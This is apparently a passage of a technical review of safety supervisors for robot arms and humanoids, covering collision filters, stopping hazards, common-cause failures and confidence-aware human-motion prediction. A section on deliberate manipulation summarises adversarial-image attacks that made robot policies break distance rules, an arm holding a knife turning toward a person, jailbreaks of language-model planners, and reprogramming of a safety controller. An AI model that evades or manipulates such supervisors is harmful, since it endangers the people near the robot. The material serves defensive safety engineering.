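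On SafeLIBERO, this raised the share of attempts without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS under the same rules. Without the points on the held object, the share fell to 76.7%. AEGIS completed more tasks (68.1% against 55.5%), but the two completed about the same share without a collision.

| Filter and test | Hazard | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
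| Hu and colleagues, simulation | Stationary objects | 82.9% of attempts had a collision | 31.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, real Franka arm | Objects | Collisions in a video | Avoided in the video, no rates given |
| Agarwal, simulation | Objects, mostly moving | 65.62% | 27.27% |
| Agarwal, real SO-101 arm | A bottle or box carried by hand | Arm touched it in 11 of 16 attempts | 3 of 16 |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation | Stationary objects | 76.9% | 8.8% |
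| Wilkinson and colleagues, real Franka arm | Clutter, a ball and a person | Collisions with clutter | h stayed positive in the trials shown |

The papers count collisions differently, so their simulated rates are only roughly comparable. A fall in collisions from 76.9% to 8.8% is a large improvement when the objects at risk are crockery, but a system that still hit people in 8.8% of attempts would be unusable. Only the last row has a person as a hazard. In that demonstration, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace while the arm completed two pick-and-place tasks. It shows that the filter can run fast enough on real sensors, but not how often it would fail. None of the three filters enforces the separation distances or contact limits in the robot standards.

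A misread request can also weaken the protection. The arm has to touch its target, so Wilkinson and colleagues delete the target and its destination from the map of obstacles, using boxes chosen based on the task description. If the target were a cup in somebody's hand, the deleted box could include their fingers. If the robot misunderstood which cup the person meant, it could delete the wrong box.

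### When no safe correction exists

SARA shield always has a checked braking manoeuvre ready. A barrier filter has no such fallback unless its designer adds one, and the solver may find no command that satisfies every condition. This happens when a person approaches too fast, or when one hand is in front of the arm and another is behind it.

The designs handle this very differently. Parma and colleagues' design brakes the arm as hard as the motors allow and drops the requirement to stay near the path until the arm can return to it. If the solver is merely late, the arm repeats its previous command. That happened in 0.0004% of control cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. Repeating a command for two milliseconds does little harm, but the arm would need to stop after a long run of late answers.

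When Agarwal's filter finds no solution, it logs the event and carries out the model's unfiltered command instead of braking. The filter therefore gives no protection in the situations where its conditions are hardest to satisfy. The paper acknowledges that this is not a certified fallback and treats its results as purely empirical. Stopping would be an obvious improvement for an arm on a table.

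The program that Hu and colleagues describe does not limit the size of the correction, so it can nearly always find a solution, but the arm may be unable to carry it out. Wilkinson and colleagues relax the task but never the safety condition. They acknowledge that avoiding a fast obstacle can require more speed than the arm has, but they describe no separate fallback for that case.

Deadlock is a different problem, in which a safe command exists but makes no progress on the task. In the one-dimensional example, the gripper comes to rest 0.1 metres from the hand while the planner keeps commanding it to move forward. A short detour might solve the problem, but the filter checks only the next command and does not search for a detour. Wilkinson and colleagues saw this mostly when the arm was holding something and needed a longer plan to get around an obstacle. In Agarwal's tests with stationary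 obstacles, the share of attempts that avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.50% without a filter to 21.94% with one that guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm.

Steering can also move a robot into positions that its learned model's training data barely covers. Hu and colleagues found that after avoiding an obstacle, the arm was sometimes higher than in almost any of the training data, and the model then behaved erratically and did not recover. They propose training on such positions. Agarwal proposes giving the model information about what the filter has changed, since it currently continues its batch of commands regardless. For a robot that acts on gestures, it may be simpler to abandon the action after a few seconds, back away and let the planner choose another.

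### When stopping is itself unsafe

SARA shield's proof counts standstill as safe, but a stationary robot can still hurt someone.

Stopping can be dangerous when an arm is holding a heavy pot over a person's head. If the gripper needs power to hold on, cutting the power drops the pot. A 5-kilogram pot that falls half a metre hits with about 25 joules of energy, more than 200 times the contact limit for a face. Under ISO/TR 20218-1, the ISO guidance on grippers, a loss of power should therefore not lead to a loss of load. Even with a secure grip, it would be better to move the pot aside before stopping. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that engineers should define approved exit states for autonomous robots in advance. For this robot, the approved state might be "pot on the table" during one part of the task and "arm held still" during another.

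If a robot clamps a person's hand, it has to move away to free it. A barrier function can help, because a negative h requires the robot to return to safety. If the gripper in the example were touching the hand, h would be −0.1 and the condition would make the gripper retreat at 0.2 m/s or more. This assumes that the sensors still detect the hand. Wilkinson and colleagues discard depth readings within a few centimetres of the arm so that the filter does not mistake the arm for an obstacle, but this could also remove a trapped hand from the map. A force sensor like the one in the SARA shield experiments is more reliable for detecting a trapped hand.

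Balancing robots are the hardest case because stopping one can make it fall. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, puts the average current humanoid at 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. If its centre of mass drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 450 joules. Only part of that would reach a person underneath, but the limit for a blunt impact on the chest is 1.6 joules. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

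A humanoid can still fall if its joints are locked, since the locked pose may be unbalanced. If it is moving, it may have to take a step or swing an arm to reach a stable stance before it can stop, and either movement could hit someone. Prather and Keller point out that this fits poorly with the usual wording in safety standards, "No new hazards shall be introduced during a stop".

They sketch one possible response to a person coming close, as an illustration and not a requirement. The robot would keep both feet on the ground, stop stepping, and hold a pose from which it would fall away from the person if it lost power. The zone that triggers this might have a radius equal to the robot's height, stretched in the direction of travel. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that the latest humanoid from Agility Robotics drops to its knees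 when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling leaves the robot less far to fall, but dropping to its knees is itself a fast movement that needs clear space.

Reliability grades such as PL d are also hard to apply to balance, because a humanoid can fall even when every component works correctly. Whether it recovers from a push depends on its stride, its load and the floor. Prather and Keller found no standard test for validating a balance function. They recommend testing whether the robot recovers when pushed or destabilised, and proving that it can fall in a chosen direction. They also say nobody yet knows how the contact limits for robot arms should apply to humanoids.

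ISO is developing a standard for robots that balance actively. According to the proposal published by the British standards body BSI, the existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not address the hazards of these robots. By June 2026, ISO had a committee draft, ISO/CD 25785-1, out for consultation, and the German standards body DIN lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt it as a European standard. The draft covers robots, legged or wheeled, that could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not cover the consumer home or the restaurant. A second part, on how to integrate these robots into applications, is still to come.

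## How independent must the supervisor be?

A supervisor can stop a dangerous plan only if the supervisor is still working when the plan arrives. If a dirty lens makes the recogniser misread a gesture and also hides the person's hand from the supervisor, the supervisor will allow a motion that it should have stopped. This can happen even if different programmers wrote the two components and used different rules.

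### What the two components can share

A supervisor can be separate from the recogniser in some respects and not in others. The next table lists seven levels, with an invented example of a fault at each.

| Level | What the components share | Fault that affects both |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | The supervisor relaxes its limits when the recogniser reports a handshake | A misread wave starts the motion and removes the protection |
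| Software | One program calculates the person's position for both | A programming error puts the hand 30 centimetres from where it is |
| Trained model | Both use the same neural network to find people | The network misses an arm in a loose sleeve |
| Sensor | Both use the same camera | Steam or the robot's own arm hides the hand |
| Computer | Both run on the same processor | An overload delays both, so the supervisor checks old positions |
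| Power | Both use the same supply | A voltage drop restarts the camera and the supervisor while the motors keep running |
| Right to change settings | The intent software can write to the supervisor's settings | A misheard "go faster" raises the supervisor's speed limit |

RHINO's supervisor has its own decision rule but shares the recogniser's camera.

Separate programs on one computer still share its hardware, and IFA warns that redundant software on a single hardware channel does not generally survive a hardware fault. If one circuit tests another, IFA also wants the part that judges the result to be outside the tested channel, for example in a separate watchdog (a device that reacts when a program stops responding). A supervisor on a remote server would also depend on the network. Agarwal runs the policy and its filter on board so that network failures and delays cannot affect the protection.

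Using two different trained models helps only if they fail on different images, and their separate accuracy figures do not show whether they do. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) therefore proposes metrics, calculated for each object in the scene, for how reliable several detectors are together.

In the factory study by Bajrami and colleagues, the right to change settings was separate, and an engineer had to approve each new field size. Without that requirement, the participating companies would not have allowed the system into a working cell.

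### How one shared fault changes the failure rate

Suppose that a robot produces one unsafe plan an hour and its supervisor misses one unsafe plan in a million. If the two failures are independent, unsafe plans get past the supervisor at a rate of

1 × 10^-6 = 10^-6 per hour

which is about one every 114 years.

Now suppose that 1% of the unsafe plans come from a camera fault that also blinds the supervisor. The supervisor misses all of these, and one in a million of the rest:

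1 × (0.99 × 10^-6 + 0.01 × 1) ≈ 10^-2 per hour

An unsafe plan now gets through about every 100 hours (10^-2 an hour), ten thousand times as often as before. Better supervisor software would hardly help, because nearly all of the missed plans come from the camera fault. Even if the software itself missed only one unsafe plan in a billion, the rate would still be about 10^-2 an hour. To reduce the fault's contribution to 10^-6 an hour, the designer would have to ensure that the fault causes no more than one in a million unsafe plans.

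As with recognition errors, most of these plans would not injure anyone, and they would come in runs.

The example shows a common-cause failure. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture slides from the Norwegian university NTNU, Rausand and Lundteigen divide the cause into two parts. The root cause is the basic fault, such as dirt on the lens. The coupling factor is whatever exposes both components to that fault, in this case the shared camera. A designer can address either part, by keeping the lens clean or giving the supervisor its own sensor.

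For safety systems with two similar channels, engineers often describe the problem with a single number, β, which is the share of one channel's failures that disable the other channel too. If each channel fails dangerously at a rate λ, both fail together from a common cause at a rate of

β × λ

With λ = 10^-6 per hour, this is 2 × 10^-8 for a β of 2% and 10^-7 for a β of 10%. A third identical channel would not lower it, because in this model a common cause disables every channel. Rausand and Lundteigen report that the checklist in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, gives β values of 1% to 10% for sensors and 0.5% to 5% for the logic that processes their signals. They also report criticism that the checklist's scores seem arbitrary. IFA considers the benefit of redundancy almost completely lost at a β of 10%. The ISO technical report ISO/TR 13849-3 includes a common-cause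 factor in its method for calculating dangerous failures per hour.

The 1% in the example is a different quantity from β because an intent recogniser is not a second safety channel. No source here measures how often one fault both causes an unsafe plan and stops the supervisor from detecting it. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) classified 126 recorded events between people and humanoids, including 13 movements caused by perception errors and 7 control or power faults. Such faults could also affect a supervisor that shares the robot's camera or power supply, but the counts do not show how often.

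### Engineering remedies

IFA's 2017 guide to the machine safety standard ISO 13849-1 includes a 100-point checklist of measures against common-cause failure. A design needs 65 points, which corresponds to a common-cause factor (β) of 2% in the standard's simplified method.

| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Protection against contamination and electromagnetic interference | 25 |
| Different technologies, designs or physical principles | 20 |
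| Physical separation of the signal paths | 15 |
| Protection against overloading | 15 |
| Protection against unfavourable environmental conditions | 10 |
| Well-tried components | 5 |
| Analysis of possible common-cause failures during development | 5 |
| Training of designers and maintenance staff | 5 |

A design can score exactly 65 points on the checklist, enough to pass, without separate signal paths or different technologies. Two identical cameras could therefore pass even though both might miss the same dark sleeve. For a robot that works near people, different sensor types deserve more weight than the checklist gives them.

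A designer could pair a camera with a laser scanner, for example, which does not need to recognise a person in an image. If, in the worked example, a second sensor of a different type misses one unsafe plan in a thousand while the camera is blind, the rate falls from 10^-2 to about 10^-5 per hour. Force sensing is even less like a camera, but it can't prevent the first contact.

Redundant channels work best when each can stop the robot alone, because the robot is then still protected if one channel fails. However, two channels can cause more needless stops than one.

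Self-tests can detect faults before they cause harm. The share of dangerous failures they detect is called diagnostic coverage. If a test detected 99% of the blinding camera faults and stopped the robot in time, the rate in the example would fall from 10^-2 to 10^-4. Adding the second sensor would cut the camera fault's contribution to 10^-7, provided the test and the sensor do not fail together. The supervisor's ordinary misses would then contribute more than the camera fault.

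A test that detects a fault must also bring about a safe state. If the system has only one channel, IFA generally requires a second way to shut the machine off, in case the first has failed. It also requires such a system to test itself about 100 times as often as people need the protection, unless the test runs when the protection is needed and stops the machine soon enough. If someone reaches into the arm's path once a minute, that means a test every 0.6 seconds.

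Some self-tests compare different kinds of data. *ActFovea* (2026) checks whether the camera images are fresh and whether the movement in them agrees with the joint sensors and the robot's recent actions. If the arm has moved but the picture has not, something is wrong. The method is meant to help a vision-language-action model recover from disturbances, and it raised task success by 9.8 percentage points when images arrived late and by 7.0 points when the actions drifted. These results do not measure how many dangerous sensor faults it would catch, but a supervisor could make the same comparison and stop the robot when the data disagree.

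Missing data should also stop the robot. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, the rules require a protective stop whenever the camera disconnects, because the camera is not a safety-rated sensor. The paper adds that no safety rule depends on the camera's accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with its rules for slowing and stopping near a person, since the same camera supplies distances to both the language model and the program that monitors compliance. A wrong but plausible distance is harder to detect than a disconnection.

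### Huang's three modules

*Towards Safe Multi-Level Human-Robot Interaction in Industrial Tasks* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2023) presents three safety modules built for a UR5e arm and describes them as independent.

- **Vision monitoring** uses a camera above the workspace. A program called OpenPose locates the joints of the human body 30 times a second, and the arm pauses while any of them is within its range of motion.
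- **Contact monitoring** measures the torque at the joints near the arm's base. The arm pauses if the torque fluctuates strongly within 0.2 seconds, and can resume after the fluctuations have stayed low for more than five seconds.
- **Intention tracking** infers whether the person is working separately or wants to guide the arm. In the first case the arm keeps away from the person, and in the second it yields to their hand.

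The team added contact monitoring because vision monitoring interrupts the arm too often when people frequently reach into its space. Intention tracking went further by letting the person guide the arm. It is both an intent recogniser and a safety measure, so if it wrongly infers that someone wants to guide the arm, it also stops keeping the arm away from them. The same error made the arm approach people in the 2025 experiment with switching trees, which tested a similar arrangement.

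The three modules are less independent than the description suggests. Vision monitoring and intention tracking both rely on OpenPose, so neither can respond to a hand that OpenPose misses. All three also run on the same robotics software, ROS.

Only contact monitoring uses a different physical signal. It responds to changes in torque, but an arm pressing steadily on a trapped hand may produce very little change. The module's rule could then let the arm start moving again after five seconds. Hand guiding also involves contact, so the module would have to distinguish expected from unexpected contact. If it relied on intention tracking for this, a misread intention would disable contact monitoring too.

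Huang and colleagues consider the first two modules ready for industry and the third still under development. They acknowledge that misjudging human behaviour could lead to dangerous actions, and they leave the integration of the modules to future work.

### A filter that reads the policy's attention

A filter around a vision-language-action model must identify which object the robot is meant to touch, or it will block every grasp. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) get this information from the model itself. Their filter, KNOWS, was built around the model π0.5 and uses that model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of an image influences the next action. They found that a single attention head, one of many units that calculate these weights, usually indicates the object the robot is about to approach.

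At every step, a separate tracker locates the movable objects. The filter takes the object with the most attention off its list of obstacles and keeps the gripper away from the rest. If no object clearly has the most attention, all of them stay on the list. If the filter finds no safe command, it stops the robot.

The comparison filter received the obstacle's true position from the simulator at the start of each attempt, but never updated it. The table shows the share of attempts with a collision, averaged over the paper's four groups of tasks.

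| Obstacle | No filter | Position fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, close to the target | 87.6% | 17.8% | 23.6% |
| Stationary, in the robot's path | 77.0% | 23.9% | 31.3% |
| Moving | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |

The KNOWS results do not show that a supervisor should read the policy's attention. KNOWS did much better than the comparison filter with moving obstacles, but the filter was using outdated positions, so much of the improvement probably came from tracking. With stationary obstacles, where an old position is still correct, KNOWS had more collisions.

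The paper also reports that, in 80 attempts at long tasks, attention on the correct object early in the attempt predicted success well. Park and colleagues suggest using this as a measure of confidence. But it also means that the attention signal tends to be worse when the policy is about to fail, which is when a supervisor is most needed. Keeping every object on the list helps when attention is unclear, but not when the policy clearly attends to the wrong cup, because the filter then stops protecting that cup.

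The filter also handles missing data poorly. When the robot's arm hides an object, the tracker keeps the last known position, which would soon be wrong for a moving hand. A supervisor could instead stop the robot or enlarge the space that the hidden hand might occupy, as SARA shield does to account for its sensor's delay.

KNOWS takes about 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step and protects only the gripper. Park and colleagues tested it only in simulation and describe its central condition as a practical safety margin, not a formal proof that collisions cannot occur.

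Agarwal's filter identifies the hazard without using the policy, so it doesn't automatically inherit the policy's mistake about the target. However, it identifies the hazard only once, at the start. KNOWS updates its identification continuously, but it shares more with the policy it is supposed to check.

### Should the components share information?

A supervisor that shares the robot's camera and computer avoids the cost, weight and calibration work of a second set, and reading the attention in KNOWS takes only 0.8 milliseconds. Sharing also gives the supervisor context: without information that a handover is in progress, it may stop the robot every time someone reaches for the plate.

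Keeping the policy uninformed also has a drawback, since a filter's corrections can push the robot into situations its training data doesn't cover. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes more varied demonstrations to address this. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that using the model's plan, or considering safety earlier in the learned system, might prevent some of the task failures their filter causes.

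The case against sharing is that even a rare shared fault can outweigh everything else, as the worked example shows, and such a fault is hard to rule out. If the supervisor uses the policy's attention, anyone assessing the supervisor has to consider how a very large neural network might fail, and repeat the assessment each time the network is retrained. This removes much of the advantage of a simple supervisor.

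The supervisor can send the policy information about how close people are and whether it has slowed the arm without weakening the protection, as long as it never waits for a reply. Sending information from the recogniser to the supervisor is also fairly safe if that information can only tighten the limits. For example, the supervisor might slow the robot when the recogniser predicts that someone is about to reach across the table. A wrong prediction would waste time, but the normal limits would still apply.

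The recogniser can reduce needless stops without any authority over the supervisor, because the planner can use the inferred intent to choose movements that the supervisor is unlikely to interrupt. The task-scheduling study by Faroni and colleagues takes a similar approach.

The difficult case is when recognised intent loosens a limit, as it does in KNOWS and in Huang's intention tracking. Objects the robot picks up need some exception. A safer design would allow exceptions only for objects that an independent sensor has confirmed are not part of a person. It would keep the force or energy limits for contact with people in place whatever the recogniser outputs.

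### When someone manipulates the robot deliberately

An attacker, unlike a faulty camera, can choose which unsafe plan the robot proposes. A supervisor that misses only one in a million ordinary unsafe plans might still miss a particular unusual motion every time, and an attacker could manipulate the policy to propose that motion repeatedly. The average miss rate would then not be a reliable measure of the danger. SARA shield's proof avoids this problem because it covers every planned motion, including any that an attacker chooses. The proof still requires that the sensor data and settings are correct and that the arm obeys the supervisor.

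*ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested what manipulated images can make learned robot policies do. On average, the manipulated policies broke distance, speed and contact rules based on ISO/TS 15066 in just over half of the tests. The rate ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the task and the policy. The team also replayed manipulated motions on a real arm holding a knife. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned towards a nearby person and approached them.

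These policies had no separate supervisor, so the study does not show how many of the motions one would have stopped. It does offer some evidence for giving the supervisor a separate trained model. The attack succeeded in 50% of tests with access to the policy and 10% without it. A manipulation designed for the policy might therefore fail against a different model, although the 10% result comes from one small test. A distance sensor that doesn't use the camera would be a stronger defence.

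Attackers can also manipulate robots through language. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks the plans of a robot directed by a large language model. A second language model turns general safety rules into specific ones for the robot's surroundings. It never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious request cannot reach it directly. A conventional program then checks the plan against these rules and replaces it if it breaks any. When attackers tried to manipulate the planner, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to under 2.5%.

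Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the conventional program always returns a plan that follows the specific rules. The robot is therefore only as safe as those rules, which a language model wrote. RoboGuard also relies on the robot's map of its surroundings, and the rules may not protect a person who is missing from that map. RoboGuard checks the steps of a plan, such as which place to go to, so the robot would still need a supervisor for speed and distance.

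A supervisor loses most of its value if an attacker can alter its sensor data, because it will then apply its rules to the wrong distances. Redundant sensors help only if the attacker cannot alter them all in the same way.

Separate safety hardware can still fail to protect people if its settings are not adequately protected against changes. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes a transport robot with safety-rated laser scanners and a dedicated safety controller that could cut power to the motors. Access to the controller was poorly protected, so researchers could change its program. The robot then still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The same weakness let the researchers disable the emergency stop. The manufacturer has since fixed the weakness.

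An attacker might also want the robot to stop. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019) warns that a competitor could halt a factory by attacking a software stop function. A forced stop could also cause a humanoid on a staircase to fall. Both the supervisor's limits and its stop commands therefore need protection.

### Cybersecurity in ISO 10218:2025

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 did not cover cybersecurity. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition requires robot manufacturers to assess cyber threats. If they find that a threat could create a security risk, the measures include user authentication, secure communication interfaces and encrypted protocols. Companies that build complete robot applications must also assess threats and prevent unauthorised access to the controls.

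Some of the new requirements directly protect a supervisor's settings and data. Safety settings need protection against unauthorised changes, and they need checksums, short codes calculated from the settings that show when they have changed. Safety messages sent over a network need countermeasures against corruption and delay. The standard also sets rules for remote control, including when local control takes priority.

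The instruction handbook must also describe the security functions, such as firewalls, and tell users what they have to do, such as installing updates. A checksum works well for detecting accidental changes, but an attacker who can rewrite the settings may also be able to replace the checksum, so access control is still essential. Like the rest of the standard, these requirements apply only to industrial robots.

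## Can the supervisor use learned predictions of people and still be certified?

SARA shield's braking check allows for a person moving in any direction at the highest assumed speed. This protects people well but also slows the robot for movements they rarely make. A supervisor that predicted people's movements would interrupt the robot less often. However, its protection would then depend on a model of human behaviour, and a separate supervisor is meant to avoid that dependence.

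Work published in 2026 brought the estimated failure rate of learned predictions of people just below the upper limit for PL d. The estimate holds only under the test conditions, and approval requires much more than a low failure rate.

### What the worst case costs

If a hand can move at up to 2.0 m/s in any direction, after 0.4 seconds it could be anywhere within 80 centimetres of its starting point. That is a sphere of about 2.1 cubic metres, and a hand lifting a cup will move through very little of it.

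*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studied the same problem with a robot car that meets a human-driven car. In a simulated roundabout, a worst-case supervisor, which allowed for anything the other car could physically do, intervened about five times as often as a supervisor that used a model of the driver (23.3 against 4.7 on the paper's measure). The simulated driver was cooperative, and there were no collisions with either supervisor.

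But a supervisor that ignores unlikely movements doesn't protect the people who make them. Someone who stumbles or jerks back from a hot plate moves in a way that a model of ordinary kitchen work may rate as almost impossible, and they are unlikely to be watching the robot then.

### Lowering trust when the person does something unexpected

In confidence-aware prediction, the robot keeps checking how well its model predicts the person's movements. When the person doesn't move as predicted, the robot relies less on the model and allows for a wider range of movements. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed the method for a small drone flying around a person on foot.

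Their model assumes that people tend to take the shortest route to a goal. Each possible step u has a score Q(u), which is minus the total distance the person would walk if they took that step first. The probability of the step is

P(u | β) = e^(β × Q(u)) / Σ e^(β × Q(u′))

where the sum covers all possible steps u′. The number β expresses trust in the model. If β is zero, all steps are equally likely, and if β is large, the person almost certainly takes the shortest route. After each observed step, Bayes' rule updates the robot's belief b in each value of β:

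b_new(β) = P(u | β) × b_old(β) / Σ P(u | β′) × b_old(β′)

Here the sum covers all the values of β that the robot considers.

Suppose a person is walking to a distant door and can take a one-metre step forwards, left, right or back. Compared with a step forwards, a step to either side adds about one metre to the journey and a step back adds two, so the relative scores are 0, −1, −1 and −2. The robot considers two values of β, 4 and 0. The probability of a step left is 1.8% if β = 4 and 25% if β = 0. The robot initially assigns a probability of 90% to β = 4. The person then steps left twice to avoid a spill that the robot does not know about.

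| | Belief in β = 4 | Predicted chance that the next step is to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 90% | 4% |
| After one step to the left | 39% | 16% |
| After two steps to the left | 4% | 24% |

After two steps, the robot treats all four directions as almost equally likely, so the region it must avoid has widened on every side. Fisac and colleagues used about ten values of β. Their method also gives older observations less weight, so trust can recover once the person becomes predictable again.

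### What happened when robots trusted the model fully

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. When the drone had the person's correct destination and nothing was in the way, full trust in its predictions worked as well as adjustable trust. When the person walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's map, the drone with full trust came closer to them than the drone with adjustable trust.

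A drone with permanently low trust also came closer than the one with adjustable trust, probably because a low β describes someone who wanders at random, and random steps partly cancel out. A low β makes the prediction vaguer, but that is not the same as allowing for a person who walks straight at the drone.

The method has also been useful with learned predictors. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) applied it to a neural network that predicts how other drivers will move. They simulated a robot car approaching a junction at 21 m/s in two situations that were rare in the network's training data.

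| Test | What the model failed to predict | Result with full trust | Result with adjustable trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues | A person avoids a spill | Drone came closer to the person | Drone almost always kept a safe distance |
| Tian and colleagues | A distracted driver ignores the robot car | Collision in 25% of encounters | No collisions |
| Nakamura and Bansal, U-turn | A driver turns across the road from the far lane | Car detected the danger 10 m before the stop line and crashed | Car detected it 52 m before the line and stopped |
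| Nakamura and Bansal, stop sign | A driver fails to give way | Car detected the danger 6 m before the stop line and crashed | Car detected it 48 m before the line and stopped |

These results show that full trust can be dangerous. They do not show how often adjustable trust would fail, because Nakamura and Bansal chose two difficult cases and tuned the lowest trust value by hand until both ended safely.

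The gain in efficiency also depends on the model. With the distracted driver, Tian and colleagues' adjustable supervisor intervened almost as often as the worst-case one. It also did so with a cooperative driver when it used a model in which drivers do not react to the robot. The driver's cooperation did not fit that model, so the robot's trust in the model stayed low.

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, made the method fast enough to use with groups of people. A graphics processor computed a prediction for one person in about 8 milliseconds, roughly 300 times faster than a simple program on an ordinary processor. They tested the method on a wheeled robot that moved at up to 1.1 m/s in a room with up to five people.

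With several people present, the predictions filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues therefore excluded fast movement from the predictions for anyone the camera classified as stationary. This helps the robot get through the room, but it gives less protection to a person who suddenly starts moving. Lu and colleagues report near misses, without saying how many, and attribute them to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour.

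The main weakness for an arm working close to people is that trust falls only after someone has moved unexpectedly. With a camera that takes 30 images a second, two observations take about 67 milliseconds. A hand moving at 2.0 m/s travels 13 centimetres in that time, so it could reach a gripper 10 centimetres away before trust falls.

The collision risks accepted in these experiments are also far too high for a safety function. Fisac and colleagues let the drone follow a plan with a predicted collision probability of up to 1%, and the planner in the 2026 experiments penalised positions only when that probability reached 10%. Both robots replan constantly, so these thresholds are not collision rates, but neither paper derives an hourly failure rate from them. The model also works by estimating the person's goal, so a supervisor that uses it contains a small intent recogniser.

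### Measuring the errors in advance

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues measured their predictor's errors on recordings and used the results to decide in advance how much space to leave around each new prediction.

In the main tests, two cameras film the person. One neural network locates 13 body joints in each image, and the system combines the two views into 3D positions. A second network takes the last 50 poses (two seconds) and predicts the next ten (0.4 seconds). It also outputs an uncertainty σ for each joint, in centimetres.

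The network's own uncertainty is not reliable enough to use directly, so the researchers corrected it with conformal prediction. This method turns the output of almost any predictor into a region that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. It has three steps:

1. Run the predictor on n recordings that played no part in its training. For each one, divide the distance between the predicted and the true position by σ. The result is a score.
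2. Choose the acceptable share of misses, ε. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (1 − ε) × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it α.
3. In use, draw a sphere around each predicted position with the radius α × σ.

The sphere is small when the network is certain and grows when it is less certain, for example when a box hides the person's arm. If α were 6, an uncertainty of 2 centimetres would give a radius of 12 centimetres, and an uncertainty of 7 centimetres would give a radius of 42 centimetres. Thumm, Frei and colleagues set ε to 0.01%, or one miss in 10,000. This requires at least 9,999 recorded examples, because with fewer the required rank would be higher than the number of scores.

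SARA shield then uses these spheres instead of the region a person could reach at full speed. The rest of its check stays the same, except that this version forbids all contact with the moving arm.

The median sphere had a volume of 0.090 cubic metres, 7.6 times smaller than the 0.686 cubic metres given by a model that lets each joint move at 2.0 m/s in any direction, as in ISO 13855. The median radius fell only by about half, from 55 to 28 centimetres, because volume grows with the cube of the radius. An arm could still work noticeably closer to a person, although the paper does not measure how much more work it would get done.

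The guarantee holds only if new movements are exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means that they come from the same mix of people and situations. Even in the laboratory, the true position was outside its sphere in 1.6 cases in 10,000, compared with a target of 1 in 10,000. One likely reason is that the calibration data came from one person and the test data from another.

The target also applies to each joint at each moment, and one prediction consists of 130 spheres, so the chance that at least one sphere misses is much higher. The researchers use an upper bound of 1.3% for this chance.

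### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Calibration offers little protection against an input that is unlike any of the recordings. A detector therefore scores how unfamiliar each camera image and each pose sequence is to the network. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector also rejects about 10% of normal inputs.

When the detector rejects an image, the system fills the gap with the pose that it had predicted for that moment. Without this replacement, the system would be almost useless, because each prediction needs 50 valid poses in a row. If the detector rejected only 5% of images at random, 92.3% of the predictions would fail. The system accepts a new prediction only if the last three poses came from real images. Otherwise it continues with the old prediction, which runs out after 0.4 seconds.

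This reduced interruptions by 24% and increased the average position error by only 1.9%. The paper's introduction attributes the 24% to real-world operation, but the figure comes from recordings. The conformal guarantee does not cover reused predictions because the calibration did not include them. If a person changes direction while the camera image is unusable, the system keeps predicting the old movement.

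The evidence that the detector improves safety is weak. The detector removed only 2 of 436 failed predictions and did not lower the estimated failure rate. It separated images of people from images of tigers very well, but people wearing heavy coats or using unusual wheelchairs would be a more useful test.

### From failed predictions to dangerous failures per hour

To calculate PFH_D with the formula given earlier, the researchers needed the number of checks per hour, the probability that a prediction fails and the probability that a failed prediction ends in contact.

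Contacts are so rare that the researchers estimated the last factor by simulation. They placed the failed predictions at random positions around a robot arm doing pick-and-place work, 265 billion times. In four cases, the arm touched the person although the motion had passed the safety check.

Four contacts are too few for a precise rate, so the calculation uses a cautious upper limit. At the chosen level of confidence, four observed contacts are still compatible with a true average of about 21.5, which gives a probability of about 8.1 × 10^-11 per failed prediction. With a check every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 an hour, the result is

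900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10^-11 ≈ 9.5 × 10^-7 per hour

The overall confidence is 99.999%. The bound is just inside the range for PL d, which ends at 10^-6. By the same calculation, a fifth contact among the 265 billion placements would have raised the bound to about 1.03 × 10^-6, outside the range. More placements could make the estimate tighter.

The next table compares this method with three alternatives from the same study.

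| How the system predicts the person's position | Median volume | Volume exceeded in 5% of cases | Simulated contacts | Bound on PFH_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction at 2.0 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 3.244 m³ | 0 | 1.62 × 10^-7 |
| Conformal, separate α for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 0.651 m³ | 4 | 9.50 × 10^-7 |
| Conformal, one α for the whole prediction | 0.413 m³ | 6.352 m³ | 0 | 1.91 × 10^-8 |
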